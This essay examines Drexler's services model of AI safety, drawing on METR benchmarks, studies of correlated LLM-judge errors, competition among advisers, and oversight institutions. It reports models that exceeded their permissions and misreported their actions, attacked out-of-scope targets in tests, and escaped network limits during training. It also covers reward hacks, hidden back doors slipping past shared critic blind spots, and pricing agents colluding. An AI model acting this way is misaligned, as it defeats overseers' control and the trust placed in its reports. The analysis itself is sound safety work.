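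The models did worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is a bounded task, since it ends when the design is complete, so a task can be bounded and still be too hard for a model that can complete a week of programming work. Training by reward is easiest where a program can check the answer, which helps to explain the difference.

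AI systems perform less well on ordinary work than on the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's internal data on real research tasks and finds much shorter horizons on those tasks. He writes that the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. METR had itself found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole work instead of relying on an automatic test.

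These measurements support part of Drexler's case. METR designs its original tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success, and it limits the time and computing power for each run. General models do so well on these tasks that they can evidently perform very difficult work within a bounded assignment. Their poorer results on messy work also give clients a practical reason to divide large jobs into well-defined pieces, though that reason will weaken if the models get better at messy work.

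The results provide less evidence about whether a system does what its client intended. METR has to check its runs for "reward hacks", in which a system gets a passing score by exploiting the test. It searches for them automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs. With a clear criterion, a system can determine when it has finished, but it may meet the criterion without doing the job.

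### Why a long task is not an unbounded goal

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and METR states that it is not how long a system can act by itself. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

The length of a task therefore doesn't determine whether it is bounded. Converting a large program from one programming language to another might take an expert a month, but the task ends when the new program does everything the old one did. A system that trades shares to increase an account balance might never do anything that would take a person more than a minute, and still have no point at which to stop.

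Length does matter to the argument about goals, however, because extra resources can be worth getting before a deadline. Suppose that a system needs two hours to get access to an additional server, which then shortens the job by a tenth. This would be a waste for a one-hour job, but a forty-hour job would take only 2 + 36 = 38 hours. The break-even point is a twenty-hour job. If every further server took another two hours to get and shortened the remaining work by another tenth, at most seven servers would be worth getting for the forty-hour job. With a goal that has no end, the system would recover the two hours every time, so more servers would be worth getting for as long as they helped at all.

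A system with a bounded assignment may still seek resources, but only up to a limit that depends on the job. Drexler writes that pursuing longer-term intermediate goals would bring "no net benefit" in a bounded task. That is right about anything that pays off only after the task is over. It doesn't apply to a password or a server that would help during the task, and longer tasks leave more time for such resources to be useful. As assignments grow longer, clients have to rely more on permissions to rule out ways of finishing that they wouldn't accept.

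### Models that exceeded their permissions

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests the model exceeded its permissions without checking back, and in some it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Both accounts draw on a Wall Street Journal report, and they don't report how often the failures occurred.

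Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain told the Journal that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The payroll assistant could face both a missing file and a locked database, and the company wants it to work around the first but leave the second alone. The assistant could open the database simply to find the error sooner, without having any goal beyond its assignment.

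Drexler's argument about goals does not address this failure, since a system can exceed its permissions while pursuing a small, finite task. In terms of the score above, OpenAI had raised the value of the results without making the model avoid unauthorised actions reliably enough. The episode supports Drexler's reliance on testing, because the company found the problem before release and withheld the model.

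The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. AISI used simulated networks to test whether the model would attack targets outside its instructions. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack through software that others depend on in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set of tasks. In some runs the model continued even though its instructions ruled out everything not on a list. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

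AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often customers would see this behaviour. The results are better evidence that a written limit on scope is not enough by itself, and that greater capability had not made these models follow it more closely.

Barriers can fail too. On 20 September OpenAI was training another model that was supposed to work without internet access. According to Mint, the model exploited a weakness in the handling of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A system that could only translate sentences could not have exploited that weakness.

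## Does competition among AI services prevent deception?

Tests and restricted permissions can both fail, so a lot depends on Drexler's other defence, having AI systems check one another. That defence fails if the systems collude, but in section 20 he argues that collusion depends on circumstances that developers control. If he is right, people could use superintelligent systems to work on AI safety.

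### What makes collusion easy or hard

Drexler lists five conditions that help a group of actors collude and five contrasting conditions that hinder collusion. He adds five design choices, which he calls natural because developers would have good reasons to make them even if they weren't worried about collusion.

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Natural design choice |
|---|---|---|
| There are few actors | There are many actors | Several different systems propose competing answers |
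| The scheme works even if some actors stay out | The scheme fails unless every actor joins | Several different critics look for faults, and any one of them can expose a deception |
| The actors have similar histories and aims | The actors have different histories or opposed aims | Proposers and critics have independent or opposed objectives |
| The actors decide repeatedly and can see what the others do | Each actor decides once, and most actions are hidden | Fixed systems without memory treat each problem afresh |
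| All the actors know these facts, and know that the others know them | The actors lack shared knowledge of much that affects their strategy | Each system gets only the information its task needs |

Suppose a water company wants an AI system to write a program that controls its reservoir gates, but fears the system will hide a back door that lets it take control later. The company asks three systems for programs and five others to look for faults, and rewards a critic for each fault its engineers can confirm. If one of the programs contains a back door, the deception works only if all five critics keep quiet, although each would gain by reporting it. A critic willing to help with the deception wouldn't know whether the other four would do the same. Since it remembers nothing from earlier jobs, it also couldn't return a favour or punish a critic that had reported a back door before.

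An honest proposer doesn't need the critics' cooperation, because its program has no back door for them to find. The client can therefore have good reason to trust a program that passes, without trusting the system that wrote it or any particular critic. Drexler concludes that, in a suitable design, adding more untrustworthy components can make the whole system safer.

In this example, the company's engineers have to settle disputes between critics and proposers, because a critic rewarded for every objection would object to everything. The engineers can check a reported back door by trying it. They would find it much harder to judge a claim that the program will damage fish stocks in thirty years, and might have to ask more AI systems.

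Drexler also considers the worst case, in which superintelligent systems infer one another's existence and conspire. He replies that systems this perceptive would also infer the existence of superintelligent systems unlike themselves, some of them acting as adversarial judges, and would see that deception was risky. This reply assumes that developers have built such different systems. If all the critics were copies of the proposer with different instructions, a system that inferred it was among its own copies would be correct. Drexler still thinks those who expect collusion have more to prove. He agrees with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the argument for robust collusion relied on many implicit assumptions and that nobody had yet made the argument explicit.

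### Five critics with the same blind spot

Critics can also fail together without colluding. Suppose each of five critics catches a false proposal half the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Now suppose that the five critics share a blind spot, which covers 40% of false proposals. If each critic still catches half of all false proposals, it must catch five-sixths of those outside the blind spot, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. Together they catch

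0.6 × (1 − (1/6)⁵) ≈ 0.60,

or 60%. A developer who tested each critic separately would see the same score of 50% in both cases. Adding five more critics would raise the figure for independent critics from 97% to 99.9%, but no number of critics with this blind spot could catch more than 60%.

This calculation assumes that false proposals fall inside the critics' blind spot only by chance. A deceptive proposer able to identify the blind spot could put all its false proposals there, and the critics would catch none of them. A proposer that ran on the same underlying model as the critics might well have this ability.

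The figure of 97% also assumes that the client will act on a single objection. If the client followed the majority, five independent critics would catch only half the false proposals, no more than one critic would catch. But a client who acts on every objection will also act on mistaken ones. If each critic wrongly objects to one sound proposal in ten, five independent critics will raise at least one false objection to 41% of sound proposals. The client therefore needs a practical way to tell good objections from bad ones.

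### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and the other had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the study took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On the smaller leaderboard, they matched 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On the larger one, the figures were about 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, as did models with the same basic architecture. Even allowing for these similarities, more accurate models had more errors in common.

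A tempting wrong answer can mislead many different systems, so a match doesn't prove that two models work alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the observed agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

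A κ of zero means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. If independent models would agree on 60% of questions and these agree on 80%, κ is 0.5. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each band, and found that κ rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

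Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A critic with this tendency is most likely to accept a false answer that it would have given itself.

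Researchers often express the effect on a whole panel as a number of independent judges. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the panel has an effective size of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared each answer with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the effective size was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, against about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges.

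Some of those sentences were ambiguous. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so a model marked "wrong" had sometimes given the same answer as a minority of human readers. Even on the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The three models come from different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Mistakes in the reference answers could account for part of this, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same questions. When the researchers altered up to a tenth of the reference answers for a panel of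 ten weaker judges, the correlation between the judges' errors hardly changed, but the same number of wrong reference answers would matter more for judges that are nearly always right.

| Panel | Number of judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
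| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The mixed panel in the last row was more independent because leading models and small ones shared few errors. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading models from different companies. A client who wants critics that make different errors may therefore have to accept some less accurate ones.

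A panel can be useful even when its effective number of independent judges is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling e-commerce data, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. They were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel did better than any single member. Judges from the same model family shared more errors than judges from different families, so changing the prompt added less than changing the model.

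Much can depend on how a client combines the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. A critic in Drexler's scheme doesn't need to win a vote, so a lone model that was right could in principle correct all the others. The client would have to recognise that it was right, which is easier when the claim is about a back door that an engineer can open than when it is about a disputed point of law.

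These studies measure honest mistakes. The models had no incentive to deceive anyone or to expose one another, so the results can't show whether critics would collude. A critic trained to find faults might also notice more than a general model asked for its opinion. But the results do weaken the idea that a client can get independent critics simply by buying models from different companies. Developers would have to create independence another way, perhaps by giving critics different information, tools and training, and then measure whether they had achieved it.

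### Can rivalry make misaligned advisers useful?

Drexler argues informally that competition can produce trustworthy answers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a user who consults several AI advisers whose aims differ from hers. She must choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she can't observe directly. The advisers have information about those facts, but each has its own preferences about what she does.

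Each adviser, or the company behind it, first commits to a rule for conducting conversations, much as a company fixes a model before releasing it. The user knows all the rules, talks to the advisers and then takes the action that looks best to her. The result concerns Nash equilibria, in which no adviser could do better by changing only its own rule.

The main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs comes close to the user's own payoff. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the advisers' payoff functions. In symbols, for every action a and every state of the world y,

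|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Here u is the user's payoff and Uᵢ is the payoff of adviser i. The weights wᵢ are not negative and add up to one, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error that the average leaves.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's objective combines the benefit to patients with a bias towards its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two companies, and each gains 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 0.2 when she prescribes its rival's. Averaging the two payoffs cancels these biases and leaves exactly the benefit to patients, so ε is zero.

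Neither company can then withhold information that would make patients better off. Suppose that if either company disclosed everything, the doctor would make the same, better prescriptions. Patients' benefit and the average of the companies' payoffs would then rise by the same amount. At least one company would gain by disclosing everything and would do so, so the original situation wasn't an equilibrium. The general theorem extends this reasoning to averages that match the user's interests only approximately. In every equilibrium, the user is at most 2ε worse off than she would be with one perfectly aligned adviser.

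This proof requires candid advice to have the same effect whichever adviser gives it. That holds if a candid adviser could teach the user which action is best. Collina and colleagues prove a second version for a user who tends towards better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. Her response may depend slightly on which adviser is candid. In a third version, the user tests all the advisers and then works only with the one that serves her best, so the requirement is unnecessary.

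They also show that the advisers have to take account of their rivals. In a small example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence attorney, the two lawyers' interests balance in the way the theorem requires. But if each lawyer chooses what to reveal as though the other didn't exist, the judge can end up worse off than with full information, even after combining what they both say.

Interests that all the advisers share don't cancel. Suppose both drug companies also gain 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug instead of none. With equal weights, the average now overstates the value of prescribing by 0.3. The constant c can divide this error evenly between prescribing and not prescribing, which leaves ε at 0.15 and weakens the guarantee by 0.3. Competition between the companies gives the doctor good reason to trust their advice on which drug is better, but less reason to trust their advice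 on whether the patient needs a drug.

Advisers' aims might also differ from the user's by accident. Collina and colleagues calculate how many advisers would be enough if each one's payoff differed from the user's by independent random errors that averaged zero. With ten actions, ten possible states, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives 415 advisers. Fewer might be enough if the weights were well chosen, but the calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If training methods pushed all the advisers in the same direction, adding more advisers would not remove the shared bias.

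Collina and colleagues tested the condition by trying to reproduce target judgements with weighted combinations of AI judgements. They used 1,000 ethical scenarios and a collection of film ratings, with 100 differently worded prompts standing in for 100 advisers. The best combinations had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser on the scenarios and about 75% less on the films. The film ratings came from people, but the target judgements about ethics came from a language model. The test also measured average error, whereas the theorem as they state it limits the worst error, so the improvement is encouraging but does not establish that ε is small.

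They then simulated small versions of the game in which the user picks one adviser, with up to six advisers to choose from. Her payoff in equilibrium was never below the theoretical bound and was often well above it. In most cases, adding a second adviser made a substantial difference.

The structure of the game excludes collusion. The advisers choose their rules at the same time, and a Nash equilibrium requires only that no adviser could gain by changing its rule alone. They also commit only once, so an adviser that breaks an agreement to hide something faces no retaliation. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of model may be needed as AI agents keep more memory and change their behaviour over time. Drexler wants to withhold such memory from the AI systems that act as critics in his proposal.

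### Agents that serve sellers at the buyers' expense

Sellers who set prices every day can remember what their rivals charged and retaliate. Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them £20, and every day 100 customers are willing to pay up to £40 for one. If both shops charge £40, they sell 50 lamps each and make £1,000 a day. One shop could charge £39, sell all 100 lamps and make £1,900, but its rival would respond the next day. If the price then fell to £21, each shop would make only £50 a day. An AI agent told to maximise a shop's profit over the year can work out that gaining £900 once isn't worth losing £950 on every later day. Two such agents might therefore both keep the price at £40 without exchanging a message.

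Each agent does what its owner wants and doesn't deceive its owner. This is aligned competition, but it harms the shops' customers, who are clients of neither agent. They pay £19 more for a lamp than they would if the shops competed on price.

Language models have colluded in experiments without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for rival sellers in a simulated market over many rounds. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, and the researchers found evidence that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. The customers were simulated and the model is now several generations old, so the experiment is better evidence that such collusion can arise than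 of how common it is in real markets.

The lamp market meets several of Drexler's conditions for collusion. There are few sellers, they act repeatedly, and each can see the other's prices. If both agents run on the same model, they are also similar. Either seller can still break the arrangement by cutting its price, which ought to make collusion fragile, but the threat of a price war discourages such cuts. The theorem about advisers doesn't help the customers either, because both shops want higher prices, and no weighted average of their interests comes close to the customers' interest in lower ones.

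A client who sets up a panel of critics can erase the critics' memory and hide each critic's actions from the others. Customers have no such control over competing shops, whose owners have good reason to let their agents watch the market. Drexler's argument that collusion is easy to disrupt is therefore much more convincing for competition within a system than for rivalry between firms.

Outsiders can also lose when competing systems merely make similar judgements. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants, each using a language model chosen at random from a set of 20. Every firm interviewed the top quarter of its list. With 20 firms, about a fifth of the applicants got no interviews, whereas independent random rankings would leave out only 0.3% (0.75²⁰). The firms all used the same job description, so presumably any sensible employer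 would have rejected some of those applicants. Still, an applicant whom one model misjudged had less chance of a fair assessment elsewhere than the number of firms would suggest.

### Competing to please the user

An adviser that gains nothing by pressuring its client can still lose customers to one that tells people what they like to hear. In section 25.7, Drexler calls the incentives "perverse" when developers compete and their success is measured by demand, because the most appealing advice will often be harmful. He makes the same point about design services in section 26.7, comparing products that win market share by being seductive to foods that stimulate the appetite regardless of health.

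This differs from the case in which Collina and colleagues let the user choose a single adviser. Their user knows how each adviser behaves and picks the one that will do her the most good, but a real user may have to choose by how the advice sounds. If someone asks two systems about a business idea, one might say that most such businesses fail and the other that this one is special. It could take years to find out which was right, and by then the second system may have won most of the customers. Competition should work better for route planners, because drivers soon notice when they arrive late.

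Critics inside the product wouldn't necessarily correct this. A developer that wants to win users can reward its critics for spotting advice that users will dislike, and the critics will then flag such advice whether or not it is true. To reward accuracy instead, the developer would have to give up some of its appeal to customers, and rivals that didn't would benefit.

Drexler expects the leading concern, as the technology advances, to be people using AI to deceive others on a large scale for profit or power. He thinks effective countermeasures will probably also need AI-enabled communication that can influence large audiences. Whoever runs those countermeasures will have to hold people's attention with true messages while competing with others who are free to say whatever is persuasive, true or not.

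## Can people and institutions direct and coordinate the services?

A critic can tell a client that a plan is faulty, but someone still has to decide what the plan is for and whether to carry it out. Drexler leaves those decisions to people. Others had suggested that competition would take the decisions out of human hands, since a laboratory that waits for human approval might fall behind one that doesn't. Drexler's answer, in section 24 of his Future of Humanity Institute report, is mostly about speed.

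### Working outside the research loop

The research loop is the cycle in which AI systems develop better tools for AI research and then use them to develop even better ones. Drexler describes three ways people can be involved. *Participation* means doing some of the work inside the loop. *Guidance* means setting objectives and judging results. *Monitoring* means watching where information and computing power go, and what new components can do, so people can intervene if something looks dangerous.

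People can guide the research without slowing it down. Participating in it does slow it, because experiments have to wait if, for example, a programmer must approve each one. People who guide the research can instead report how well its latest components worked in real products. The systems that manage the research can use those reports to decide where to direct resources next, while the experiments continue.

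Drexler limits this argument to basic research, such as work on algorithms and training methods, because the results of that research need not affect the world until somebody builds an application with them. Applications bring other risks, and he says many will need extensive human involvement. He also leaves open what kinds of misbehaviour the monitors should look for and how they should intervene. In Section 24 he therefore gives good reasons to think guidance need not delay research, but he doesn't try to show that the guidance will be effective.

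Suppose an automated laboratory improves its training method every six hours, and a safety team needs two days to assess each version. If the laboratory doesn't wait, it will have made eight more versions by the time the team reports a dangerous flaw, and all eight may have inherited it. If it waits, each version will take 54 hours instead of six, slowing research to a ninth of its speed. Drexler could reply that the laboratory should keep working but release nothing until the team has approved it. This would preserve most of the speed, provided the improvement process itself doesn't affect the outside world.

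That condition can fail. In September 2026, an OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot while it was still in training, so no application was involved. OpenAI's monitoring worked in that people noticed and stopped the run, but the model had already acted outside the laboratory.

### Understanding, time and the power to refuse

People can direct a service only if they understand its results well enough to judge them. It is easy to confirm that a new training method raises a test score by five points, but much harder to tell whether the method also makes systems more likely to hide their mistakes. A reviewer who sees only the score has no reason to check for this.

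People also need enough time to reach their own judgement. Discussing strategic decisions, Drexler suggests that a hurried leader could scan a menu of excellent options and make a "quick, gut choice". A human would still formally make the decision, but if the leader has no time to ask what the menu left out, whoever or whatever drew it up has made most of the decision.

Finally, people must be able to say no. A firm that has dismissed its accountants can't easily refuse the accounts its AI system produces, even if it doubts them. The power to refuse also matters inside institutions. *Liberty by design*, a self-published essay, points out that companies, governments and armies all need human labour and fail if enough people leave. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under a direct order, which limits what a commander can do, but a fully automated army would remove that limit.

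Task alignment doesn't replace this restraint and could weaken it further. An AI service that does exactly what its client intends will carry out orders that a human employee would refuse, unless its designers count the results as harmful side effects. So a society could keep people in charge of every service and still have fewer people able to stop a bad decision than it has now.

### Tools that help people judge

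In section 23, Drexler describes several ways he expects AI to make human guidance easier. People could explain what they want in ordinary language, and the development system could ask about anything unclear. Systems could learn what a task is for by watching people do it. When thousands of copies of a system are in use, one user's correction can improve all of them, so each user has to correct fewer mistakes.

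Drexler proposes training models of human approval on records of how people react to what others do. These models would help supervisors direct their limited attention. He thinks it should be easier to predict that people would be concerned about an action than to predict whether they would finally approve of it. A system that predicts concern but can't confidently predict approval can stop and ask. Suppose a service makes 1,000 decisions a day, ten of them are objectionable, and its supervisor can examine thirty. Choosing thirty at random would turn up an objectionable decision about once every three days. If a model put eight of the ten among the thirty most doubtful decisions, the supervisor would see eight every day. But the supervisor would then hardly ever see the kinds of mistake that the model doesn't recognise.

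Drexler points out that predicting how people would react to an event is different from predicting the event. A model of approval could flag a drug trial that deceives its volunteers, since people's reaction is easy to foresee. It wouldn't flag a trial of a drug that will damage the volunteers' livers if nobody has predicted the damage. People also disagree about what they approve of. Drexler thinks the criteria for approval might be fairly simple for a self-driving car but intractable for a task with broad effects on human affairs.

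In 2023 Drexler wrote that language models already provide such models of approval. This makes them easy to obtain, but the planner and the model that checks its plans may then be the same language model in two roles. Models tend to share mistakes, so if the planner wrongly rates a plan as acceptable, the checker may do the same. Drexler writes that the potential of these tools "by no means assures the desired outcome".

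### How biomedical research divides up judgement

Drexler's fullest example of human-directed coordination is biomedical research, in section 28. Each system needs to be aligned only with its own job, and none has the general task of curing cancer. The overseers include regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups. Even a single new treatment draws on many kinds of expertise, and Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating the whole field as one task for one system to learn.

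One service might propose molecules for a new cancer drug. Other services could predict which are poisonous, schedule the laboratory work and write the plan for a clinical trial. An ethics committee can reject the plan, a patient can decline to take part, and a regulator can refuse to license the drug.

In this field the law already requires human judgement. Drexler writes that oversight "is not optional (it is part of the task)", and he singles out decisions about investment, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients. A firm that skipped the ethics committee to save time couldn't legally sell the drug. This legal requirement is a stronger reason to expect effective guidance than the argument about research loops, because the institutions involved can refuse approval. But many other fields lack such institutions. A company that uses AI services to design a social network,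 for example, usually doesn't need a licence or an ethics committee's consent.

Medical institutions could also struggle to keep up. If AI services produced ten times as many trial plans, a committee that used to spend five hours on each plan would have half an hour. AI tools could summarise the plans and their likely consequences for people, as Drexler suggests, but the committee would then depend on the summaries.

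Dividing the work doesn't remove the hardest questions about values either. Somebody has to decide how to split money between childhood cancer and dementia. Drexler accepts that such choices must weigh costs and benefits to people, and he can leave them to funders and legislatures. But if a service ranks the proposals and the funders nearly always accept its ranking, the service comes close to having the general job that the division of labour was meant to avoid.

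### Is human error somebody else's problem?

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a broader objection in the discussion under Shah's summary. He had read a draft of Drexler's report and was disappointed that the final version devoted only about three short paragraphs to how people themselves are unsafe. He also disliked Drexler's framing of the problem as a question about what people might choose to do with their new capabilities. Dai preferred to ask how to design the combination of people and AI to minimize the total risk.

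The difference affects who is responsible. Dai worried that developers could read Drexler and conclude that services are coming anyway, that their job is to make one work, and that how people use it is someone else's concern. Yet AI can make human errors more likely. AI systems often perform worse when conditions differ from those in their training data, a change researchers call *distributional shift*. Dai thought that AI would do something similar to people by changing their circumstances faster than their judgement could adapt. For example, a voter who has learned to spot a dishonest newspaper may have no defence against a thousand friendly and persuasive chatbots, and the chatbots' developer will have helped to cause any mistake the voter makes as a result.

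Shah replied that the services model made him more optimistic about such problems. Safety in that model already depends on services for testing, monitoring and checking objectives. Developers could add services that estimate how disruptive a new technology will be, look for blind spots in people's thinking, or warn that a plan would remove options people may want later.

Dai asked how anyone would build systems to warn people about disruptive technologies. Machine learning has few past examples of such technologies to learn from, and the next one may not resemble them. A narrow system would probably miss what is new about it. A general reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many of the technologies that people needed to be warned about. People would also need a way to tell whether to trust its answers.

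Shah said he could not really explain how to build such services. He expected AI to handle more and more complex tasks, as it had before, by dividing them among simpler services. Dai answered that the services needed for safety might then come late, because they would have to be built on many others. Dai added that it would be hard to keep people from using the simpler services in the meantime. Shah agreed and doubted that anyone was arguing otherwise.

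Neither of them concluded that machines should choose people's ends. Dai argued that the quality of human choices depends partly on how developers design the services, and some of Drexler's report supports this. In Section 23, Drexler treats helping people to guide a system as part of developing it, which is hard to reconcile with a developer ignoring what users will do. But he doesn't explain who will pay for this help when clients don't want it, and clients with blind spots are unlikely to order a service that looks for them.

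### The open agency model

The 2019 report gives more detail on what people should decide than on how AI systems should be organised to bring those decisions to them. Drexler described some of this organisation in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). He contrasts a single agent, which plans and acts for its own goals, with an "open agency", in which different systems propose plans, criticise them, carry them out and monitor the results.

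| | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The agent has goals of its own, which may include gaining power | People give goals to the planning models as prompts |
| Plans | The agent plans internally, perhaps in secret | Several models write competing plans, and independent critics help people choose |
| Actions | The agent acts, perhaps against opposition | Several agents each carry out limited steps, with schedules and budgets |
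| Control | People confront one powerful and possibly deceptive system | Independent monitors evaluate progress, and people revise the plan |

Suppose a city wants a new tram line. It gives several models the budget, the districts the line must serve and a limit on demolition. They produce forty routes, and critics examine the costs, the geology and the effects on residents. The council chooses one route, discards the other thirty-nine, and lets contractors and AI services build the first section while separate monitors compare the work with the plan. If the ground turns out to be unstable, the council can change the route before the second section begins. Drexler emphasizes the discarded proposals because a model that writes plans on request, most of which nobody will use, does not need the goal of getting any particular plan carried out.

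Drexler stresses that the model describes roles, not the systems that fill them. A very capable general AI system could fill any or all of the roles, so the proposal accommodates the shift from specialised to general systems better than his original picture did. He also expects plans to be easier to inspect than the inner workings of a neural network, because whoever carries out a plan has to be able to read it, and people can reject a plan that its author explains badly.

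People can still misjudge a plan that they can read. If the council picks the highest-scoring of many plans, it tends to pick one whose merits the critics have overestimated. Suppose the plans' true merits follow a bell curve, and the critics' errors are independent and just as widely spread. On average, half of the winning plan's apparent lead over a typical plan would then be error. Generating more plans would raise the winner's real quality, but it would raise the overestimate by the same amount. This happens even if every model is honest, and a model that had learned what the critics overlook could make the overestimate larger.

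One reader of the proposal objected that selection can work against alignment even when each component is mostly aligned. The reader also thought an open agency might decide too slowly to defeat a hostile AI system or to do the work people would buy an agent for. Drexler accepts that single agents may be efficient and harmless for narrow, fast tasks such as driving. He recommends open agencies for work such as building a factory or developing a drug, where people already separate planning, management and auditing. He also acknowledges that dangerous agents may exist outside the agency, and writes that stopping them may "require a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve".

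Drexler's later essays move from the single project to society. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together twenty-seven articles from two years, treats intelligence as a resource that people can steer through structured workflows. The newsletter Import AI (2026) concluded from Drexler's work that good outcomes depend on the institutions that direct AI. He writes less about how those institutions might fail. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists several questions that he mostly leaves to others, including when people would still want agents and how concentrated economic power will become. If only a few companies can afford the largest models, they may end up designing the workflows through which everyone else is supposed to steer AI.

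### Attaching consequences to rules

An open agency has monitors, but Drexler doesn't specify what should happen to an AI system that breaks the rules. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose a formal system of penalties for groups of AI agents. They worry that agents that seem well behaved separately may collude when they interact, as the sellers' pricing agents did.

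Their system has a public rulebook, the manifest, which lists what agents may not do and the penalties for doing it. A *governance graph* maps the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In one version, an agent is active, warned, fined or suspended. Each further violation moves it toward suspension, and good conduct can move it back. A monitor called the Oracle compares public records, such as prices and action logs, with the manifest. The Controller then imposes the penalty that the manifest prescribes. A permanent log lets people check what happened.

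Pierucci and colleagues use a distinction between norms and rules from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A *norm* states who must do what, and when, while a *rule* also sets a penalty for disobeying. An instruction in an AI agent's prompt is a norm, since nothing happens to the agent if it disobeys. The governance graph turns the instruction into a rule by adding a penalty.

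In the mathematical version, an agent that would get a payoff uᵢ(a) from the combined actions a gets

uᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(a)

instead, where Sᵢ(a) is the penalty. If the penalty for a violation is larger than the most that any agent could gain by it, obeying the rules pays better. The proof covers an agent that breaks the rules alone and is certain to face the penalty. Collusion is a joint violation. In the lamp market, a shop that raised its price alone would simply lose its customers, but each shop earns £950 a day more when both charge £40 than when both charge £21. A fine has to outweigh that joint gain. It would have to exceed £950 for each day of collusion if the Oracle noticed every time, and £4,750 for each day it caught if it noticed only one day in five.

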